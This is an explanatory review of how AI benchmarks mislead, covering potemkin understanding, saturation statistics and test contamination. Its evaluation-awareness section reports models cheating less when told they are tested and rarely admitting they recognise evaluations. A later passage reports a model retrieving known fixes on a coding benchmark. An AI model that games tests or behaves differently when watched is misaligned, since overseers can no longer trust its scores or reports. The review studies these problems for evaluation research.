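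An obvious objection is that people who can define a concept also misapply it. Mancoridis and colleagues answer with examples of errors that nobody who understood the concept would make, but they do not report how often people fail the same tasks. This is a serious gap because their argument depends on the models' mistakes being unlike human ones. Some of the tasks, such as spotting a cognitive bias in a Reddit post, are probably hard for anyone. McCoy and colleagues had much stronger evidence that BERT's errors were unlike human ones.

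One could also object that defining a concept is too easy a test of understanding, since many students can recite the quadratic formula but can't use it. In a further analysis, Mancoridis and colleagues required correct classifications as well as a correct definition, and found that models did only modestly better on later questions. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten further questions correctly. A model with a 90% chance on each question would get all ten right only about 35% of the time, so the measure makes fairly good performance look poor.

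Mancoridis and colleagues' other two tests need no human graders, because they check whether a model's answers are consistent. In one, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, in fewer than 2%. In the other, a model that had answered a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, wrote related questions, answered them, and graded both its answers and versions it had deliberately made slightly wrong. Claude 3.5 correctly worked out that two people were third cousins if one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather, but then did not grade that answer as correct. Overall, the models misgraded 31% of the answers, which the researchers report as a potemkin rate of 0.62 and regard as a lower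 bound.

The models that did worst on one test were not the ones that did worst on the other. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were by far the least consistent on the first test but among the three best on the second. Gemini 2.0 contradicted itself in fewer than 5% of cases on the first test but had the worst result on the second, 43%. If both tests measured how well a model grasps concepts, their results should have been more similar. The second may partly measure how leniently a model grades, since a model that approved of everything would misgrade half the answers.

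The study gives mixed evidence on whether newer models do better. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, was the best of the seven at classifying but tied for worst at editing. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates describe only that period. The argument about keystones requires only that a model could misunderstand a concept in some way that people do not, so it does not depend on the rates.

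### Whether performance can ever be enough

The natural defence of test scores is that nobody observes understanding directly in people either. A teacher infers it from what pupils write and say. If a model succeeded at a wide enough range of tasks, refusing to infer that it understands would look like prejudice.

This is a strong argument, and the studies of HANS and potemkins are compatible with it, because both sets of researchers found failures of understanding by looking at more answers. Mancoridis and colleagues define understanding a concept as interpreting every relevant example correctly. They object only to inferring understanding from a short list of questions chosen for people. If understanding requires something beyond right answers, such as a conscious experience of meaning, then no benchmark result could settle whether a model understands.

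Deciding how broad the success has to be is harder, and counting test items does not settle it. Another 100,000 pairs from MNLI's source would have left BERT's score about where it was, while a few pairs with subject and object swapped would have exposed the shortcut. An item is useful if a model with the ability would answer it differently from a model relying on a plausible substitute. That substitute was word overlap in the case of HANS, and it may be a memorised answer when an exam question has been online for years.

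Sühr and colleagues similarly want tests that put a theory in "grave danger" of failing, a standard they take from the psychologist Paul Meehl. They imagine a new benchmark of general intelligence whose makers point out that models with high scores on other intelligence benchmarks also score well on theirs. This is a weak test, because all the benchmarks might be tracking how much computing power went into training. A higher average score can also be poor evidence of general intelligence. By their count, MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training on law can raise a model's average more than extra training on chemistry, but this wouldn't show that the legal training had made the model more generally intelligent.

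Language models are easier to test than people in one respect. A researcher can reorder the answer options and ask the same model again, or give several models the same extra training so that they are equally prepared. These checks give better evidence of understanding than comparing a model's score with the average student's.

A low score can also mislead. BERT did well on other tests that required it to tell subjects from objects, so it probably had the information it needed for the swapped sentences. McCoy and colleagues think training on MNLI had not led it to use that information.

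### When a model recognises the test

A model can score well on a benchmark of how it tends to behave, such as whether it cheats or respects restrictions, because it recognises that it is being tested, just as a learner driver can keep to the speed limit because the examiner is in the car. Recognising the test is not enough to pass one that measures ability, such as a calculus exam. A model might also hide an ability by failing on purpose, but most of the current worry is about behaviour.

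Recent models often recognise when they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for the model before it, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Counting how often a model mentions a test can therefore badly underestimate how often it has recognised one. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute reports that its pre-release tests suggest that, more broadly, several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

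Recognising a test does not distort a model's benchmark score if the model behaves the same way regardless. cheema (2026) calls this evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and complains that Anthropic wrote too little about it in its report on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. When Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during audits, it found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour had changed, or whether the change was for better or worse.

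In at least one case, a model looked better behaved when told that it was being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The study took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

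Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. All six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the evaluation's purpose.

Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was false. This may explain why one line had such an effect on Fable 5.2, since the line mentioned agent behaviour as well as a benchmark, though the models and tasks were different.

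A safety score, good or bad, may show only whether a model guessed what its testers wanted. Making the test more realistic may help, but the developer still needs to know what the model does in ordinary use. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has started to directly track how that differs from the model's behavior in tests.

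## Saturation: when a benchmark no longer separates the best models

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles, each with its own rule that the solver has to work out from a few examples. In November 2026, ten entries on the leaderboard of ARC Prize, which runs the test, had the same score of 98.5%. The scores could not show which of the ten was best, so the benchmark was saturated.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are too close to tell apart but not near that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated, and a better model could still score measurably higher.

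A benchmark can saturate without any model scoring 100%, as ARC-AGI-1 did. It can also remain useful after models pass the human average, as long as their scores still differ. Saturation also depends on which models are being compared. In October 2026, two new models scored 22.7% and 74.0% on ARC-AGI-1, so the benchmark could still distinguish between weaker models.

Wrong labels lower the score a model can reach by answering correctly. If 3% of a test's recorded answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 97%. Faulty marking can also lower this score, as in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where some tests rejected working programs. These errors make a benchmark saturate sooner, but models that score well below the limit are still easy to separate.

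Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, is a different problem from saturation, but it can cause saturation by pushing every model's score towards the maximum. It can also raise one model's score above those of equally capable models, so that the benchmark appears to show a difference in ability.

### Comparing two models

Suppose two models score 95% and 96% on a benchmark of 500 items. Each score has a standard error, and if the models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference combines the two:

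√(0.95 × 0.05/500 + 0.96 × 0.04/500) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 points.

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 2.6 points, so a 1-point difference could easily be chance. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 3,300 items.

Both models answered the same 500 items, though, and their errors are probably not independent, because some items are hard for every model. A better comparison goes item by item. Items that both models got right, or both got wrong, contribute nothing to the difference between them. If b is the number of items that only the first model got wrong, and c the number that only the second got wrong, the margin is about

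1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The first model made 25 errors and the second made 20. The margin depends on how many they share:

| Errors in common | Only the first model wrong | Only the second model wrong | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected if errors are independent) | 24 | 19 | 2.6 points |
| 15 | 10 | 5 | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 0.9 points |

With 15 shared errors, the difference still falls within the margin, but about 1,150 items, instead of 3,300, would reduce the margin to 1 point. In the last row, the formula understates the uncertainty because there are only five disagreements. Two equally good models would split five disagreements 5–0, one way or the other, about one time in 16.

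The paired comparison also removes the effect of some wrong labels. If both models give the true answer to a mislabelled item, both are marked wrong, so the item doesn't affect the difference between their scores. But nobody can make this comparison from a leaderboard that publishes only total scores.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar and colleagues wanted a measure that they could apply to many benchmarks using leaderboard scores alone. They took the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divided the gap by its standard error:

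R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m).

The saturation index is exp(−R²). It equals 1 when the top five models are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The paper calls a benchmark highly saturated if its index is at least 0.7.

The formula has the same form as the one for two models with independent errors, except that m is the square root of the number of items. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because test sets range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have extremely small standard errors. For MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, m is about 22. The top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives R = 0.30 and an index of 0.92. With m = 500, R would be 1.40 and the index 0.14.

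The final column of this table repeats that calculation for the five benchmarks whose figures Akhtar and colleagues set out in full:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index using every item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
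| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

LiveCodeBench counts as highly saturated, but the top model leads the fifth by 3.9 points. That gap is 2.9 ordinary standard errors, which most statisticians would accept as a real difference.

The study covers 60 text benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and usable leaderboards, then added others to fill gaps, such as benchmarks in several languages. Twenty-three researchers helped record 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, its size and who wrote the items.

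By the published index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more. This count is sensitive to how the index is calculated. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items instead of its square root, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five bands. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48% stayed in the same band. The ranking of the benchmarks by saturation changed much less, with correlations of about 0.9. The study is therefore better evidence of the benchmarks' relative saturation than of how many are saturated.

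The index also leaves out the second half of the definition. Akhtar and colleagues estimate the ceiling as the best observed score, so the best model always reaches it. LiveBench has the highest index in the table although its top models score only about 79%. They acknowledge that LiveBench has probably stagnated, but they still count it among the 29.

### What goes with saturation

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated. Of those more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years, but the difference was not statistically significant. Age was a more consistent predictor in a regression that included the other properties. Akhtar and colleagues think developers keep adjusting their models to a fixed test until the scores converge, though they say they cannot identify the cause from their data.

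Benchmarks with more items had lower indices, partly because the formula includes the number of items. If two benchmarks have identical top scores, the larger one automatically gets the lower index. Writing more items is still good advice, for the reason explained in the two-model example.

Expert design may delay saturation, but evidently not for long. The 24 benchmarks that experts put together were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues mention ARC-AGI as one that had lasted despite long exposure. A year later, however, ten entries were tied on ARC-AGI-1, and the top five on its successor, ARC-AGI-2, were within two points of each other.

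Hiding the test data made no significant difference, though many researchers would have expected it to, since developers cannot train on items they have never seen. However, only eight of the 60 benchmarks had private test data, so the study could have missed even a fairly large benefit. ARC-AGI-1 does show that hiding test data is not enough to prevent saturation. Its organisers report top scores only on tasks they have not made public (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), but models can learn to solve a type of puzzle without having seen the particular ones in the test.

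Two other safeguards did no better. Benchmarks that ask for free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which may explain the difference.

The first version of the study, from February 2026, has the same main counts but defines a saturated benchmark as one where "future improvements are not possible". For the version in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning, Akhtar and colleagues changed this to improvements that the test could not detect, which is more accurate, since a model can improve without the benchmark detecting it. They also added the checks on the square root and the number of models, without which readers of the first version could not tell how much the figure of 29 depended on those choices.

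### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

The leaderboards behind that study are already out of date. ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 as a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which a player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. People could solve every game. In an early ranking that R&D World reports, the best model scored 0.50%. These are the best later results for OpenAI's models:

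| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% | no official score |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The setups differ in what a model retains between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for these two settings in July. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup, GPT-5.6 solved all six levels with both settings on.

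Many reports described GPT-6 Astra's result as a jump from 7.8% to 99.9%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two figures came from different setups. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large gain.

Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated depends on the setup. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup, which clearly separated the levels, but all six were between 96.7% and 99.9% in the adapted setup.

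The setup may change which model comes first. The standard-setup score for GPT-6.2 comes from ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In another post, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz gives a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the same setup, nearly nine points higher. ARC Prize's main results table, which does not label the setups, puts GPT-6.2 ahead, 100% to 97.72%. ARC Prize says it reports both setups because one compares models under identical conditions and the other shows what each can do with its maker's own tools. A buyer probably cares more about performance with those tools, but a researcher comparing the models themselves should use the scores from identical conditions.

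Scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, have risen almost as fast. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, had predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. That figure alone does not establish saturation, because if the next four models scored 70%, FrontierMath would still separate them from the leader, though it would have little room left to measure further progress.

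### What a saturated benchmark is worth

One could argue that a benchmark paper stops being useful once its benchmark saturates. Its main contribution was a way to compare models, and that no longer works for the models researchers care most about. A method or theorem from the same year may still be useful in ten years. ARC-AGI-3 had a perfect score within eight months of its launch, and a conference paper can take nearly that long between submission and presentation.

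Akhtar and colleagues, however, regard saturation as neutral, and as good news when the benchmark is a valid measure of a well-defined ability, because it shows that models can do the task. The scores also record when models became able to do it.

Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and counted how many actions they needed for each level. It expected that even a model that solved the games would need far more trial and error than a person. But in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model has worked out how a game operates, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Researchers could discover that the original prediction was wrong because ARC Prize had recorded how many actions people took as well as whether they won.

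The makers had also said in advance that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a model had general intelligence, because its games are small and deterministic, with fixed goals. This limits what anyone can conclude from the 100% score but makes the remaining conclusion more credible.

A saturated benchmark can no longer rank the best models, but much of its other value can survive. How much survives depends mostly on the work done before saturation. If the benchmark's creators established what the items measure, checked the answers and collected a human baseline, a score near the ceiling is a finding about models. If they only gathered hard questions, the score shows only that those questions are no longer hard for models.

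A benchmark that no longer separates the best models can still be useful for studying other questions. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde used ARC-AGI-1 to study how much a small network can learn from very little data. The network, trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, solved 44% of the public test puzzles, so the benchmark is still far from saturated for this purpose.

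### Harder tests, new items and joint scales

The usual response to saturation is to build a harder benchmark. ARC Prize has replaced its test twice and is considering how a fourth version might evaluate open-ended innovation or AI systems that improve themselves. A harder benchmark can separate the best models again, but it often measures something else, and its scores do not continue the old record. ARC-AGI-2 has puzzles with stated examples, while ARC-AGI-3 has games that a player must explore, so a fall from 90% on ARC-AGI-2 to 1% on ARC-AGI-3 does not mean that a model got worse.

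Organisers can instead make the conditions harder, as ARC Prize does by requiring programs in its competition to run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best ARC-AGI-2 score in the competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The limits therefore delayed saturation, but not for long. ARC-AGI-3 still leaves room for improvement under these limits. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using one graphics card for nine hours.

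Renewing the questions is a better remedy for memorisation than for saturation. LiveBench's questions are updated regularly, yet it had the highest index of the five benchmarks in the table. New questions of the same difficulty will be just as easy for a model that has the ability being tested. If the difficulty changes, scores from before and after the update are not comparable. Matching the difficulty is hard, as the second ImageNet test set showed.

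A joint scale tries to keep the record continuous when tests change. It can use the model of skill and difficulty that Recht and colleagues proposed for ImageNet. A simple version for whole benchmarks is

log(p / (1 − p)) = skill − difficulty,

where p is the model's share of right answers. Suppose an old benchmark has difficulty 0. Model A scores 90% on it, which gives A a skill of 2.2, and model B scores 98%, for a skill of 3.9. B then scores 50% on a new benchmark, so the new one has difficulty 3.9. If model C scores 80% on the new benchmark, its skill is 5.3. We can now compare C with A, although they never took the same test.

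The link between the two benchmarks is only as reliable as B's scores, and B was nearly at the ceiling of the old one. If B had scored 99% instead of 98%, its skill would have been 4.6, and the new benchmark's difficulty and C's skill would both have risen by 0.7. A one-point change in the middle of the range, from 50% to 51%, moves skill by only 0.04. Models that score in the middle of both benchmarks therefore provide a much safer link. Using them requires running the new test before the old one saturates and keeping the old results for weaker models.

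As with ImageNet, the scale works poorly if the models are good at different things. Differences in setup are also a problem, since GPT-6 Astra would appear at two very different points on the scale for the same games. A joint scale can keep old results useful for longer, but researchers still need to know what each benchmark measured and how it was run.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers decide at the outset when to revise or retire a benchmark, and that leaderboards show margins of error and the spread among the top models. These changes are easy to make and would at least stop model developers from presenting a half-point lead as progress.

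## Contamination: when the test has been seen in training

HumanEval is a set of 164 programming exercises. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave one of them to ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a language model from Baidu, and let it keep writing after it had answered. The model solved the exercise, then wrote out the next four in the test, none of which were in the prompt. It gave them in order, with their official solutions, and reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from the original file. This is hard to explain unless the training data contained the test.

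A sound score requires test data that are independent of the model. Contamination removes that independence, but how much harm it does depends on what the model saw.

### What the model may have seen

In one primary-school mathematics problem from GSM8K, a robe needs two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, so it takes three bolts in all. In the table, "too high" means higher than the model's accuracy on new items of the same kind.

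| What the training data contained | Example | Score | Comparison with other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact item | The robe problem and its answer | Can be too high | Unfair if they had not seen it |
| A paraphrase | A curtain made from two rolls of red cloth and half as much yellow | Can be too high | Unfair if they had not seen one |
| The answer, in another source | Release notes naming a feature that a coding test looks for | Too high for a test of problem-solving, but fair for a test of knowledge | Unfair in the first case |
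| Practice at the same kind of task | Thousands of other word problems | Accurate | Unfair if they had less practice |

Seeing an item in training doesn't always raise the score, since a model that could have solved the robe problem anyway gains nothing. The third row is the hardest to judge. A model that learned a chemical fact from a textbook has the knowledge a chemistry exam is meant to test, but a model that read how someone fixed a bug has not shown that it can fix bugs.

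Practice doesn't make the score false, because the model can solve new word problems. The comparison misleads only if a reader takes a higher score to mean a better design or more general ability. If every model had instead seen the same test items, all the scores could be too high while the ranking stayed right.

### How much leaked items help

Qin and colleagues tested 20 benchmarks for leakage in four base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. They counted an item as leaked only if a model wrote out the whole question, any answer options, and the recorded answer. ERNIE reproduced 96% of HumanEval, 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA, and 80% of GSM8K in this way. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA, and 0.8% of GSM8K.

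They then recalculated each model's average, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6 and went from first of the four to last, while DeepSeek fell only from 78.0 to 76.5.

This penalty is harsh, because it assumes that a model would have failed every leaked item if it hadn't seen it before. ERNIE's GSM8K score falls from 91% to 17%, but the published figures imply that it solved about 92% of the leaked problems and 86% of the rest. The 74-point fall clearly overstates how much the leak helped, though the six-point gap may understate it, since the researchers may have missed some leaked problems. The study is very good evidence that ERNIE had seen the tests, but much weaker evidence that it is the worst of the four models.

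### The SWE-bench Verified audit

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software. Each of its 500 problems is an issue that someone reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects and that a programmer later resolved. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. The changed code must pass all the hidden tests. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

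OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and discarded those with obvious faults. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

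The auditors took the 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found that 82 of them (59.4%) had flaws in their tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In one problem, the model has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

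The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model had trouble with. The 82 flawed problems are 16% of the full benchmark, which is still well above the earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The audit did not cover the other 362 problems, some of which could have tests too easy to pass.

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the problem description did not explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning included a statement that Django, the web framework being repaired, might have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. The model had apparently learned the answer from Django's release notes.

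To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, trying different prompts over 15 turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all recalled specific fixes. Claude quoted a comment from the code that the fix had changed. Gemini, given only a problem's identifier, reproduced details of the description and the fix word for word.

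GPT-5 had access to the official fixes and could have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 fixes each model could recall. The audit therefore shows that all three models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores.

Flawed tests and contamination are separate faults that distort scores in opposite directions. A capable model that was not trained on text containing the name `get_annotation` will probably fail that problem, so its score will be too low. A model that has memorized the name can pass without working out the fix, which inflates its score. The faults need separate remedies, better tests for one and cleaner training data for the other.

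But the two faults interact. When a correct fix isn't enough to pass, remembering the official one is a large advantage, and the remaining differences between top models may reflect memory more than skill. The 31 problems that made OpenAI suspicious account for 6.2 points on a 500-item benchmark, slightly more than the entire gain over the previous six months. Memory may not explain all 31, but it could plausibly explain much of that gain.

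OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. When OpenAI questioned models about that benchmark, it found fewer and milder cases of recall, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

### What later audits found in SWE-bench Pro

That recommendation did not last. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks, also taken from the history of real projects. The day after OpenAI's announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the required behaviour. In one task, a correct solution would fail because the benchmark's makers had copied tests written when a bug made the project's "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of".

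Datacurve, the maker of a rival benchmark, found wrong verdicts on about a third of the trials it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Later in 2026 OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In it, software engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, and a process using AI agents judged 27.4% broken. OpenAI estimated the share at roughly 30% and retracted its recommendation.

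If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, yet the top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some broken tasks were too easy, which partly explains the high score. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. But about 25% had other faults, so models must have been passing some tasks that should have been very hard to pass.

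Some models found the known fix during the test. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful attempts. When Jain's team at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, blocked access to the answers, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. An older model, Opus 4.6, lost less than a point. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the same weakness. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark over copied solutions.

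This is a failure of the test conditions, and cleaner training data would not prevent it. It also shows again that how much a model is exposed to answers differs from how much it benefits from them. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the 87 points, but closing access lowered the score by only 14, so Opus 4.8 could evidently have solved most of those problems without looking up the fixes.

### GSM1k: the same test with new questions

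A direct way to measure the benefit is to write a second test that matches the first and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, paid people about $180,000 to write and check 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without using language models.

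The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. The researchers discarded any problem for which a second person got a different answer, then dropped others until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

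These are the differences in accuracy for some of the model families. A positive number means the model did worse on the new problems.

| Family | Models tested | Smallest to largest drop, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | 3.5 to 8.0 |
| Xwin-Math | 3 | 3.4 to 6.4 |
| Phi | 6 | 1.1 to 6.3 |
| Mistral | 10 | −0.1 to 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | −1.2 to 0.9 |
| Claude | 4 | −2.2 to 0.9 |
| Gemini | 4 | −3.8 to 0.6 |

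For a model with 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error on such a difference is about 3 points, so many of the individual drops could be chance. The evidence is that the drops are consistent within model families. All six Phi models and nine of the ten Mistral models did worse on the new problems. The size of the drop also depends on the prompt, and a different prompt reduced it from 6.2 points to 2.3 for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

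The strongest models of the time showed almost no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been able to solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues tentatively favor the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one of its models.

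Memorised test items don't fully explain the drops either. Models that assigned the GSM8K test questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, which had one of the largest drops, assigned them a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose published training data included a few GSM8K items, dropped very little. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark indirectly, by training on similar problems or by keeping whichever version scores best.

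### A newer study of the same question

In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated new questions automatically. A language model turns each old problem into a template, a program that picks new values, and a program that computes the answer. Doing this for all 1,319 GSM8K test problems cost about $100. The method is far cheaper than having people write new problems, as Scale did for GSM1k, but it only produces variations on old ones.

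The researchers tested 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Average accuracy rose by only 0.35 points on GSM8K, but it fell from 84.5% to 70.3% on the 2024 problems from the much harder AIME exam, where every model did worse. The drop was about half as large for the 2025 exam, which had been public for less time.

Accuracy on the AIME problems might have dropped because the new values made the arithmetic harder. To check this, Cheng and colleagues applied the same process to Beyond-AIME, another hard but less widely used set, and accuracy stayed essentially the same. This control is good but imperfect, because 11 of its 100 "new" problems only restated the old ones and new numbers may affect the two sets differently. Familiarity probably explains much of the AIME drop, but 30 problems are too few to show exactly how much.

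The GSM8K result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' explanation for the strongest models. Having seen a problem makes little difference to a model that can easily solve it. It helps most on problems at the edge of the model's ability, which are also the problems that separate the best models on a benchmark.

Without a control like Beyond-AIME, a drop in score is much harder to interpret. Qin and colleagues also reran MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones. Qin and colleagues suggest that models have become fitted to the familiar tasks, but the altered tasks may also be harder.

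### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied practice, the last kind of exposure in the table. A base model learns to predict the next word, while a benchmark may require it to pick A, B, C or D. Developers narrow this gap by adding questions and answers to the training text, or by choosing the mix of text that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider this cheating, but it leaves models unequally prepared for the test.

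They compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe such practices in their reports. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε.

Here A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and ε is noise. The constant c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and α is how fast they improve after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computing power. That advantage was 7 points on MMLU, the large multiple-choice exam, and 19 points on GSM8K.

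To correct for this, they gave every model the same further training before the test. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero.

Two further experiments support the explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the practice to only some copies of the older models, and those copies gained an advantage of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to that of the newer models. Giving both groups the same further practice then removed the advantage.

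The other experiment used ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks that normally score a model by which answer it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format, but they scored 11 to 12 points higher when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice. Memorised answers can't easily explain this, because the questions had not changed. The newer models were apparently better at answering multiple-choice questions rather than more knowledgeable.

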